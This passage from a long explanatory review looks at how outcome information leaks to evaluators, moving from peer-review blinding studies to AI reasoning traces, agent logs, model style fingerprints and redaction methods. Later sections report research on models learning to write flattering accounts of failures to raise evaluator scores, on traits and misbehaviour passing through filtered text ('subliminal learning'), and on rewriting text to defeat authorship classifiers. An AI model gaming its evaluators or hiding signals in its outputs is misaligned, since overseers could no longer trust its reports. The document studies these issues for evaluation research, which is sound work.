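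Public preprints should raise the rate further, but the evidence is mixed. Shah cites NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, where a little over half of the submissions were also online as preprints. Of those, 21% had been seen by at least one reviewer, or roughly one in nine of all submissions. In another study that Shah cites, over a third of reviewers at two leading conferences admitted to searching for their assigned papers online. Participants in a 2011 experiment with economics papers needed only about half a minute to find a working paper and its authors. But few of the ecology reviewers said they had seen the work as a preprint or at another journal.

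Whether recognising an author reveals a study's outcome depends on how the reviewer recognised them. A reviewer who recognises an author from the lizard studied learns nothing about the findings, except perhaps what that author usually finds. A reviewer who has heard the talk or read the preprint has probably seen the result. At ASE, 21 reviewers based their guesses on having previously reviewed the paper or read a draft, and three on having seen a talk. Together they account for about 2% of the conference's 1,029 reviews. At the theory conference, where reviewers who knew the authors had typically come across the paper elsewhere, the figure could be as high as 24%. These are only rough guides to how often a reviewer of a results-masked paper would already know its result, since none of these conferences was hiding results.

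### How a reported rate can mislead

The measured failure rate of blinding depends on what is counted. At OOPSLA, 85% of guesses were right, 50% of papers had an author whom a reviewer identified, and 26% of reviews contained a correct guess. Times Higher Education's *Objections to double-blind peer review ‘unfounded’* (2018) reported that reviewers who guessed were correct 75%, 50% and 44% of the time at the three conferences. The true figures are 72%, 85% and 74%. The article had used percentages of papers instead of guesses, and the PLDI percentage came from an error in the study. Le Goues and colleagues write that no reviewer identified an author of 44% of PLDI papers, but their data show that at least one reviewer did so for 44% and none did for 56%.

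Some rates are too low because reviewers who recognise an author don't always report it. The question was optional at all three conferences, and 17% of OOPSLA's program committee opted out. If the committee's 26% rate was calculated from a total that includes their reviews, and they would have recognised authors as often as their colleagues did, the true rate would be about 31%. The *Functional Ecology* figures come from a survey after the review, and reviewers who had a good guess may have been more likely to answer it, which would make the rate too high.

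Measured failure rates can also be too high because the question prompts a guess. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers might not have thought about the authors if the form hadn't asked. Generous marking raises the rates further. The three conferences counted naming one author out of five as a correct guess, and the ecology trial's 90% includes partly correct guesses. Several of the journal studies also tested weaker blinding than a careful author would use. Cho and colleagues, for example, had names removed from title pages and acknowledgments but left references to the authors' own work in the text.

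Reviewers' confidence isn't a good guide either. The chairs at the three conferences several times heard a committee member say they had been sure a colleague had written a paper, and then learned they were wrong. A study that records only whether reviewers think they know the author would count these wrong guesses as failures of blinding. In one sense they are, because a reviewer who wrongly believes a paper is by a famous researcher may still favour it.

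Sometimes a reviewer's judgement of a paper influences their guess about what was hidden, rather than the other way round. PLDI accepted 7% of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25% of those on which every guess was wrong. If papers had been accepted because reviewers recognised a famous author, those with only wrong guesses should have been accepted less often, unless the reviewers were wrongly guessing famous people. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associated work they admired with researchers they knew, and so were more willing to name someone. Similarly, a reviewer who likes the methods of a results-masked paper may guess that the study worked.

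A few papers can also strongly affect the measured rate. At PLDI, 13% of the papers received three or more guesses each and accounted for 40% of all guesses. In one of the medical trials, every reviewer received the same paper, and 26% of the 90 blinded reviewers correctly named its authors. That is a fairly precise estimate for one manuscript, but the rate for another might have been 5% or 60%.

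## How does a reasoning trace give away its conclusion?

Hiding the result of a reasoning trace is harder than hiding the result of a paper or a medical chart, because every step in the trace is meant to produce the answer. Even with the answer removed, the rest of the text can show a grader what the model answered (an answer leak) or whether that answer was right (a correctness leak). Either leak can happen without the other. A grader may work out that a model answered 15 to a physics question without knowing whether 15 is right. Another may read "this agrees with the published value", with the value itself missing, and conclude that the model was right without learning what it answered.

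### A trace with its answer removed

Here is an invented trace for an easy question. A teacher buys seven boxes of 12 pens and gives three pens to each of 23 pupils. How many pens are left?

1. Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens.
2. There are 23 pupils and three pens, so 84 − 26 = 58.
3. Wait, each pupil gets three pens, so I need to multiply. 23 × 3 = 69.
4. 84 − 69 = 15.
5. Check: 69 + 15 = 84, which matches.
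6. The answer is 15.

An editor who deletes only line 6 leaves the answer in lines 4 and 5. If the editor then deletes every 15, line 4 reads "84 − 69 =", and anyone can work out the answer. Cutting lines 4 and 5 completely doesn't help much, because the reader still knows that the pupils got 69 of the 84 pens.

The reader could have solved this question without the trace, so the guess baseline for the correct answer is close to 100%. But the question alone doesn't show what the model answered. Suppose the model had mistakenly written 23 × 3 = 66 in line 3. A reader who saw 84 and 66 could infer that its final answer was 18.

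The trace also contains clues about correctness. The false start in line 2 suggests that the model found the question difficult, which makes a wrong answer more likely. A hedge such as "it's probably 15" would have a similar effect. The successful check in line 5 suggests that the answer is right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it tests only the subtraction. In the faulty version, the check would read 66 + 18 = 84 and still succeed, so a reader who relied on it would become more confident in a wrong answer. Noticing that 23 × 3 is not 66 isn't a leak, because finding such mistakes is the grader's job.

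Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tried the first of these deletions on 300 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer and gave the rest to a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B. It answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. When Garcia also put errors into the last third of each shortened solution, the model was still right 92% of the time, so the earlier steps were usually enough.

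Some models recovered the answer less often. A larger model from the same family recovered it 27% of the time, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces recovered it 54% of the time on competition problems. Both still beat their scores from the questions alone, which were 10% and 1%. The solutions came from the benchmarks and were probably tidier than the traces models write themselves. The solutions also kept the last calculation, which usually contains the answer in grade-school problems.

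### When does the answer settle?

Deleting a commitment from a trace leaves its consequences behind, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this dependence in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting text at the start of traces. They asked three models for 50 kinds of list, each with one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a mild reason to leave that item out, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of ordinary answers, but with the inserted reason it appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 14% of Qwen3-8B's and 7% of Qwen3-235B's. If an editor deleted the inserted sentence from a trace that had led the model to omit Einstein, he would still be missing from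 the list.

Models also often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. Researchers can find this point by cutting a trace after each sentence, making the model answer immediately, and seeing when its answer stops changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three models on maths, logic and science questions. Typically, a single sentence moved the model from low confidence to its final answer. This shift often came after 13% to 23% of the trace with Google's gemma-4-26B, and after 43% to 68% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The study excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so models probably settle earlier on a typical mix of questions.

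Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the settling point, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer, but 28% of answers changed when half of its numbers were altered. One possible reason is that the later text repeats the answer, and some of the altered numbers were those repetitions. If so, an editor would have to find and remove the answer in many places, often in the middle of sentences that appear to be rechecking it.

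*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on Qwen3 models. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer at least once in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote 760 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on average. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer stayed the same from before any reasoning to the end of the trace.

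In Garcia's tests, models fixed their answers early much less often, in fewer than 5% of cases. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can pick one of four options immediately, but it usually can't name the result of a long calculation until it has done most of the steps.

The difficulty of the question matters too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial traces: making the model answer early, training a classifier on its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. On a general test that mostly requires recall, the early answers and the classifier were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance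 and improved at similar rates, although the rates matched more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

Evaluators usually see only the text, so a model can settle on an answer well before a blinded reader could tell what it is. But Gemini's results may understate what a reader could infer, because Gemini could reply "N/A" when the text seemed inconclusive. As with the blinding questionnaires, a reader who had to guess might have done better.

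Sometimes the trace mainly justifies an answer the model had already reached. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, a question about the term "New World Order", the classifier was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the first step. The trace then went through all four options three times, and the classifier's confidence didn't change. A trace like this might leak through its slant, for instance if the model looks for faults in every option but one. None of these studies tested for that. The reasons in such a trace may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. When Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left out the expected item, it mentioned the inserted reason only 35% of the time.

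### Clues that the answer is right or wrong

The simplest clue to correctness is the length of the trace. On maths problems, Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when the model had changed its guess along the way and 306 when it had gone straight to its final answer. A long trace therefore suggests that the model changed its guess, which is only weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

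*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) used length to predict which final answers were wrong, with F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.58. An F1 score combines the share of wrong answers a method catches with the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were wrong. A rule that called every answer wrong would score 0.46 if 30% were wrong and 0.57 if 40% were. For two small models on a set of yes-or-no questions, length did match or beat the paper's more elaborate measure, which uses signals from inside the model.

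Trace length can also fail as a clue. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, found that models wrote about as much after a first step that was already sufficient for the correct answer as after a wrong one. Part of any link between length and error comes from difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more mistakes. A grader who can see that a question is hard would expect more errors whatever the trace's length, so that part belongs to the guess baseline. To isolate the leak, a researcher would have to compare long and short traces for the same question.

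A trace full of doubts is some evidence that the model was unsure, but a single "wait" near the end is much weaker evidence. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation on the recall test. They found about two per 100 steps in traces where the classifier was confident throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in the others, which suggests that expressions of doubt partly reflect real uncertainty. But Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often wrote hedges and rechecks after its answer had settled, with almost no effect on its confidence. The two findings are compatible because the first compares whole traces and the second looks at individual sentences.

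Early mistakes are more informative about the final answer than later ones. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) labelled each segment of a trace as valid or invalid and found that more than 85% of switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* found that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer. A grader who reads the opening carefully can therefore often predict the result without any leak.

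Other researchers can predict success from a model's activations. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a signal of success within the first few tokens of the trace, even after balancing the questions for difficulty, and *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found one before the model had written anything. A person reading the trace can't see activations, so these results don't show that the text leaks the outcome. They would matter for an evaluator program with access to the model's internals.

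### Finding the first leak

An editor who wants to cut a trace before it gives away the answer has to know where that happens. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, located this point while studying whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones. Three stronger models wrote traces for three sets of problems:

- AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999
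- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options
- ZebraLogic, puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house and what each person owns

The researchers divided each trace into ten segments of roughly equal length, usually splitting at the ends of sentences. They then looked for the earliest segment by which the trace had explicitly stated the correct answer.

For AIME, a program searched the text for the correct number standing on its own. For the other two sets, where a trace can state the answer in many ways, the researchers gave the correct answer and all ten segments to a model from DeepSeek. The model had to find the complete answer in one continuous statement, without solving the problem, inferring anything unstated or combining separate remarks. A statement split across two segments counted as a leak in the later one. For ZebraLogic, the model also recorded when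 each fact about a house first appeared.

The researchers checked 50 of the model's verdicts for MMLU-Pro and 50 for ZebraLogic by hand and agreed with all of them. With samples that small, the true error rate for each set could still be as high as about 6%. They didn't check AIME by hand because a search for a number always gives the same result, but that result can still be wrong. If the teacher in the pens example had 24 pupils, 12 pens would be left, and the search would wrongly flag "Seven boxes of 12" as a leak. Small answers are especially likely to cause these false alarms.

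To see how much the leak mattered, the researchers gave four weaker models the first segment of a trace, then the first two, and so on. On AIME, when these models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. Their accuracy stayed low until the later segments and closely followed the share of traces that had already stated the answer, so leaks on AIME mostly come late. In the one case the researchers describe in detail, the answer first appeared 70% of the way through the trace.

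The weaker models did much better before the leak when they could continue the reasoning themselves, with 88% of first correct answers on AIME coming before the trace had stated the answer. Of 494 partial traces examined that had helped a weaker model solve a problem it had failed without help, about half gave only an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, and almost all the rest contained some of the working. A capable reader can therefore often work out the answer from an unfinished trace. The 88% figure is probably too high as a measure of this, because a model counts as successful the first time it is right on any partial trace, even if it later gives a wrong answer.

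On MMLU-Pro, 64% of first correct answers came before the leak even when the models had to answer at once. This is weak evidence about the traces, because the weaker models could answer 41% to 63% of these questions without them. On ZebraLogic, when the models had to answer at once, 40% of first correct answers came before the trace had stated the full solution. But by the time of a first correct answer, the trace had already stated an average of 83% of the individual facts. A trace can leak a puzzle's solution gradually, so a detector that looks only for the complete solution will date the leak too late.

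Cheng and colleagues searched only for the correct answer, so their method may never count a trace that ends in a wrong answer as leaking. A grader who should not know the model's answer must not see wrong answers either, so an editor using the method for blinding would have to search for whatever answer the trace reached.

Their study also suggests a way to find leaks without knowing the answer. When all four weaker models gave the same answer to an AIME problem, the trace had already stated the correct answer 67% of the time. When they agreed on the same answer for two segments in a row, the figure was 92%. If they agree before the answer appears, the trace may already imply it, or the weaker models may share a mistake.

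### Answers a detector doesn't catch

A detector that looks only for stated answers will miss answers that a reader can work out from the text. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) used such a detector on short hints in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to ten hints for a hard maths problem, and a larger model then tried to solve the problem with one hint at a time. Because the training rewarded hints that led to correct solutions, the small model might have learned to solve problems itself and put the answer in a hint.

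To test whether hints gave away the answer, the researchers gave another model the correct answer and one hint, and asked whether the hint contained the answer or something mathematically equivalent. They didn't search for the answer's exact text because short answers often match unrelated numbers. The model flagged 0.44% of hints, and 3% of problems had at least one flagged hint.

This shows that the hints rarely stated the answer, but it doesn't prove, as Labiad and colleagues say it does, that leaks can't explain their results. The detector's instructions were to ignore partial setups that stop short of the final value, so a hint for the pens problem that read "subtract 69 from 84" would pass. The detector also judged each hint separately, so it would miss two hints that gave the answer only when read together. The solver saw one hint at a time and couldn't combine them, but a person reading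 the whole list could. Training also made the hints more concrete, and a concrete hint is more likely to imply an answer.

But their own results suggest that implied answers weren't common. Even with the best hints, the larger model solved only about 2% of the problems on a single attempt, and it would probably have solved more if the hints had made the answer obvious. The success rate in 128 attempts rose from 19% without hints to 39% with them, as one would expect if the hints mostly helped the model try different approaches.

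A reasoning trace is much longer than a hint and contains far more of the working, so finding that few traces state the answer would be less reassuring than finding the same for hints. A leakage probe that uses the question alone as its baseline would catch more leakage. Garcia ran a similar experiment and found large gaps even after removing the stated answer. Rewriting a trace often fails to close such gaps.

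### Logs of AI agents

Some AI systems work as agents, which means that they take actions such as running code or searching the web, see the results and decide what to do next. Their logs have the same problem as medical charts, where the staff's later actions show how the patient was doing. Suppose that a reviewer has to judge an agent's first attempt to fix a login page, and an editor has removed the test results:

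1. The agent edits the login code.
2. The agent runs the tests. (Result removed.)
3. The agent edits the login code again.
4. The agent runs the tests. (Result removed.)
5. The agent writes a summary of the fix for the user.

Step 3 suggests that the first attempt failed, and step 5 suggests that the second one worked. An agent that repeats a web search in different words probably found little the first time, and an agent whose log stops at the maximum number of steps probably never finished. These clues can mislead, because an agent may edit working code to tidy it up or write a cheerful summary after a failure.

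No published study seems to have measured how often readers can guess an agent's success from an edited log. The closest evidence comes from Datta and colleagues, who gave models a task in which they chose a tool. The choice almost never changed during the trace, so the written reasoning mostly followed a choice the model would have made without it. An editor who removed the tool's name would therefore often leave a long argument for using it. But the task ended with the choice, and the researchers didn't test whether a reader could tell if the tool had worked.

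Cutting the log after step 1 would hide how the first attempt turned out, but where to cut depends on which action the reviewer is judging. A reviewer judging the second edit needs to see the first test result, because the agent had seen it.

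## Why is leakage harder to prevent in text written by AI?

An editor can cut a hospital chart at the moment of a decision, but an AI system's account of a decision often can't be divided this way. Suppose a company's AI agent picks a supplier in March and the supplier goes bankrupt in June. In July a manager asks the agent to explain the choice, and it writes an explanation with the bankruptcy already in its files. The agent wrote every sentence after the result, so an editor can't separate an earlier part to keep. If the agent kept notes in March, it may have rewritten them several times since, because rewriting a page takes almost no effort.

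People also write accounts after the event, as in finished papers. But they rarely rewrite a whole file, and their colleagues often have emails from the time that an evaluator can compare with the account. Nobody seems to have published a test of this argument. A researcher could test it by having a model explain the same decision before and after learning the result, and checking whether readers of the later account guess the result correctly more often.

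### Clues in ordinary words

Deleting sentences works well when a single sentence gives the secret away, but experiments show that some clues survive. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) had AI models draft documents for an outside reader and then told them to withdraw one item, such as a personal detail or an internal figure. Some of the final documents mentioned what the model had taken out. A second model that saw only the final documents recovered the item from 303 of 1,239. When the researchers deleted the sentence about the removal, it recovered the item from 24. When they instead deleted a different sentence of similar length, it recovered the item from 293.

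Other clues are not contained in any single sentence. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which an AI judge reads the log of an agent's failed task and has to find the step that caused the failure. In one test, the developers made an agent fail at text-based games by adding an instruction to its prompt at one step. Finding the mistake should require comparing steps. In one run, for example, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, but an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

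Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scored each step from its own words alone, and it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. After they deleted phrases that recurred in faulty steps, such as "repetitive loop", it still found the faulty step in 98.4% of runs. The classifier relied heavily on common words like "already", "so" and "now", which an editor would have no reason to remove. The structure of the logs also revealed the faulty step. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step because of the way the developers had restarted the agent.

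These scores probably overstate the problem for ordinary logs, because the planted instruction may have changed how the agent wrote. In a second test that mixed planted errors with mistakes agents had made on their own, a similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. A log's structure can still reveal natural mistakes. In a separate set of 320 natural failures, a classifier that saw only each turn's position, length, role and formatting markers found the mistake 63% of the time. Some of that success may only reflect where in a run mistakes usually happen.

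### Recognising the model

Style can also show which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart answers from five chatbots. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. After the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, a classifier was right 89% of the time. When they replaced every word with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings and bullet points, it was right 73% of the time.

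Those models date from 2024, but newer ones are also easy to tell apart. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents, and classifiers identified the right model 86% of the time on average. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Given text from four sizes of one Qwen model, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the right size 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Classifiers may also do worse on unfamiliar subjects or on models released after their training, a problem that *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to address.

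Knowing which model wrote a text can be good evidence of its outcome. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the machine-learning papers published up to a certain date and asked for five research ideas that later papers would pursue. They repeated this for 52 topics and 12 dates. When the models worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one idea matched a later paper in 95% of the tests for Qwen2.5-14B, 76% for GPT-4.1 and 53% for Qwen3.5-9B. An evaluator who recognised the model and knew these figures could guess which sets of ideas had succeeded.

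Li and colleagues also ran a blind rating of 832 ideas from some of these models. The rater, a smaller OpenAI model, saw each idea's title, rationale and approach, but not its source or whether it came true. They concede that "writing style may still reveal model identity", but they didn't test whether it did. The harm should be limited, because the rater was scoring how specific each idea was, not whether it had succeeded.

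The ratings also contained some information about success. Later papers matched 41% of the vaguest ideas and 21% of the most specific, probably in part because a vague idea is easier to match. That information belongs in the guess baseline, because anyone could have noticed the vagueness on the day of the forecast. A model's score on this test doesn't belong there, because nobody knew it until the later papers came out.

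Counting an evaluator's correct guesses can fail to reveal a leak through style. Suppose an evaluator receives equal numbers of answers from two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the evaluator can't tell the models apart, the best estimate is that each answer has a 70% chance of being right, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. An evaluator who recognises the models by their style can use 90% and 50% instead, which improves the expected score to 0.17. The expected share of correct guesses stays at 70%, because "right" was already at least as good a guess as "wrong" for every answer.

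Experiments support the claims that writing style reveals which model wrote a text and that some models succeed more often than others. No published study seems to have tested whether evaluators who see unlabelled text recognise the model and change their marks as a result.

### Asking a second model to remove the clues

Having another model rewrite the text often fails to remove the clues. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the chatbots' answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still named the original chatbot 91% of the time. After the answers were translated into Chinese, the figure was 92%. Xu and Gao had a model from DeepSeek reword the faulty steps in their game logs, and their classifier still found 273 of 285.

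Yuan and colleagues tried to make text by one model pass as text by another. The best of six published rewriting methods succeeded 33% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected if the classifiers were picking among the four models at random. A system they trained for the purpose succeeded 61% of the time. This makes style less reliable as proof of where a text came from, but a similar system might help with blinding by rewriting every model's text in the same style. Nobody seems to have tried this to hide outcomes.

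A rewriter can also add clues. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that classifiers that guess personal traits from writing judged people to be older, and to have stronger moral concerns, after GPT-3.5 rewrote their texts. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that one method of identifying AI text became less accurate when a paraphrasing model rewrote the human texts as well as the AI ones. It attributes this to the paraphraser's own style, which made the sources harder to separate. A shared style helps hide results if every file is rewritten the same way, but if an editor sends only the failures for rewriting, the rewriter's style will mark them.

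A redactor can also add clues more directly, by mentioning that it removed something. Zhang and colleagues describe a developer's analogy in which an agent is asked for tomato and eggs and adds pork. When the user objects, the agent takes the pork out and names the dish "Tomato and Eggs (Without Dongpo Pork)". They tested six models, including GPT-5.6, and found similar behavior. After being told to withdraw an item, the models mentioned the change in 57% of replies in ordinary conversations and 50% when working as agents. Readers recovered the item from about 13% of all the replies.

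Most of these remarks came before or after the document itself. Within the document, the rates were 5% and 14%, so discarding the model's surrounding remarks removes most of the problem. Telling the model in advance what to leave out didn't reliably prevent the remarks. In a comparison of matched tasks, 36% of replies mentioned the exclusion when the user had ruled the item out from the start, compared with 65% when the user withdrew it later.

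A note that "the outcome has been removed" is harmless to blinding if it appears in every file. Notes compromise blinding when they name the outcome, as in "I removed the reference to the patient's death", or when they appear only in files where there was something to remove, even if the wording is neutral.

### Four treatments compared

The table compares four ways to treat the same text before an evaluator sees it. A fixed template gives every text the same short fields, such as the problem, the options and the choice.

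| Treatment | What it removes | What it leaves | Useful content it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | Everything after the cut, including later reactions to the result | Style, earlier clues, and the point where the text stops | Later steps, including mistakes that a grader should see |
| Masking the answer | The stated answer and obvious equivalents | Working that implies the answer, doubts, length, wording and layout | Little, unless the answer runs through the working |
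| Paraphrasing | Exact wording and some layout | Meaning, order and most signs of the original model, plus the rewriter's own habits | Usually small changes of meaning, such as a lost hedge |
| Fixed template | Layout, order and much of the tone and length | The choice of content, and fields that are blank or thin | Anything without a field, including how one point led to another |

No study seems to have put the same texts through all four, so the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

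Cutting the text is the only method that can guarantee the removal of a result, provided that everything before the cut was written before the result. It does little to disguise the author. Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified the chatbot about half the time from a single token, since some chatbots have favourite opening words, and longer extracts stopped helping much after about 256 tokens. The choice of where to cut can also leak information. If an editor ends each log at the agent's mistake, readers can find the mistake by looking at the last line, as they could in the game logs.

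Masking is easy but weak. In Garcia's test, a small model recovered the answers to 96% of maths problems after the sentence stating the answer had been removed. Checks for leaked answers can have the same weakness if they look only for a stated answer. Labiad and colleagues told the model they used to check hints not to solve the problem and to judge only whether the answer's value was present.

Paraphrasing seems to lose little content if the instructions are strict. Reviewers checked 60 of the reworded steps for Xu and Gao and found that 56 meant the same as the originals and four differed slightly. But an accurate paraphrase also keeps any clue to the outcome that lies in the meaning.

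Templates remove more, though nobody has measured how much. In the closest experiments, summaries cut accuracy in Sun and colleagues' study from 97% to 58%, still nearly three times chance. Telling models to answer in plain text, or in one paragraph of at most 100 words, helped much less, and four open models could still be told apart 91% and 93% of the time, respectively. Standard summaries worked better in the British prostate trial, but only after the researchers learned which details to leave out.

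Using a template can cause serious problems. One of the forecasting systems that Li and colleagues tested passed its ideas through a program that sorted them into fields. The field for the idea's approach had a median of four words, and the list of key terms was empty for all 3,120 ideas. The blind rater judged this system's ideas the vaguest. Without the original text, Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system had written vague ideas or the program had removed the detail. The short and empty fields would also make the system easy to recognise.

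The same trade-off applies to tools that redact AI agents' logs. *RedAct* (2026) describes a tool that edits the logs so that readers can't copy the agents' skills. It removed 71% of the key items while keeping most of what an auditor needs, including the final answers. A tool for blinding would have to remove those answers too, so it would probably leave the auditor with less of what they need.

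### What training can build in

Developers often train a model by having an evaluator score its outputs and adjusting the model to produce more of what scored well. This rewards any feature the evaluator responds to, whether or not anyone intended it. If an evaluator gives slightly higher marks to accounts that sound as though things went well, the model will tend to write that way about its failures too. The tone would then reveal less about the outcome, because it would appear in accounts of both successes and failures, but it would still raise the marks. An editor who deleted only statements of the result would leave the tone in place.

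That argument is general, and none of these studies tests it on hidden outcomes. Two experiments make it more plausible. Yuan and colleagues trained their rewriting system on one classifier's scores, and the rewrites also misled four classifiers that were not used in training. So what a model learns from one evaluator can work on others. The researchers also warn that a model trained only to improve the score can change the content, so they added a check for factual accuracy.

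Training can also teach an evaluator to rely on leaked cues. Xu and Gao trained two small models to find the faulty step in the game logs, using the correct answers as labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, where the reasoning had originally stopped, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. Before training, the same change had lowered the larger model's score by fewer than five points, so the training had evidently taught it to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

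Training experiments also provide evidence that AI text can carry hidden information. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning". Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. The same method also passed on broader bad behaviour from teachers trained to misbehave.

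Gisler and colleagues tested the same idea with paraphrases. Their teacher models reworded sentences about unrelated subjects, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one. The effect was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles, under three for elephants and wolves, and not distinguishable from zero for owls.

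This effect has limits. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the two derive from one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that takes less computation because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 13% when given none. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits that did take hold faded only slowly as each new model learned from the one before.

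These experiments show that text can pass a strict check of its content and still carry information about the system that wrote it. They don't show that a reader could pick up a hidden result this way, because a favourite animal isn't an outcome, and the students learned from thousands of examples, whereas an evaluator usually reads a text once. The risk is clearest for an evaluator that developers have trained on text from the model it now has to judge.

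### What is easier with AI text

In some respects, AI text is easier to blind than human text. A developer can log exactly what a model received before it made a decision, which nobody can do for a doctor who also saw the patient's face and talked to a nurse. A separate group of readers could then use the log to provide the guess baseline. But the log would not include what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues gave their models only papers from before each cutoff, but they acknowledge that a model's training data might have included later ones.

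A developer can also pause the system before a result exists. If an agent has to write down its plan and wait while someone copies it to a file the agent can't edit, the saved plan can't reveal the result or be rewritten afterwards. This delays the agent's work, but it gives AI text the same protection as a registered report. Li and colleagues recommend it for forecasting, with researchers storing the forecasts before the relevant papers appear.

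Another advantage is that researchers can test whether judges use a clue by moving it and leaving everything else alone. Xu and Gao added a bland sentence to each step after the agent's mistake, so that the reasoning no longer stopped there. Three judges that hadn't been trained on the logs had given 536 correct answers between them, and only one of those answers moved to the new stopping point. These judges weren't following the clue, even though it was in the text. Zhang and colleagues compared documents with and without a history of changes, keeping the task and the final requirements the same. Li and colleagues propose writing each forecast in a vague and a specific version to separate good forecasting from loose wording.

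With an agent, the researcher can sometimes rerun the decision. Suppose an agent's plan worked, but only five of 50 reruns from the same point succeed. The original success was mostly luck, so an evaluator who knows about the reruns has less reason to be impressed. The reruns also show how often a well-informed judge should expect success, which is hard to estimate for a surgeon or a midwife. This only works if the researcher can reset the situation, which is possible with a software test but not after the agent has emailed a customer.

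## Can an AI evaluator be kept from knowing the outcome?

A developer can hide the result of an agent's test run from an AI evaluator by leaving it out of the file, because nobody has written about it anywhere else. This doesn't work for a case that made the news. A language model asked whether NASA's managers were right to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 has almost certainly read in training that the shuttle broke apart. People remember famous cases too, but an editor can look for a reviewer who has never heard of the case. It is harder to find out what a model has read, because its training data cover far more cases than any person could study and most developers don't publish that data.

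The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Most tests of this remedy come from forecasting, where researchers can detect that a model remembers outcomes because it predicts them too well.

### Telling a model to forget

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting tournament website. The total is 477 questions in their abstract and 470 in their methods section. The answers to 201 questions became known before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so all nine models had probably seen those answers in training, while the answers to another 276 became known after all of the cutoffs. In some runs, the researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, before any of the answers were known. A model that could follow this instruction would forecast the older questions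 no better than the newer ones.

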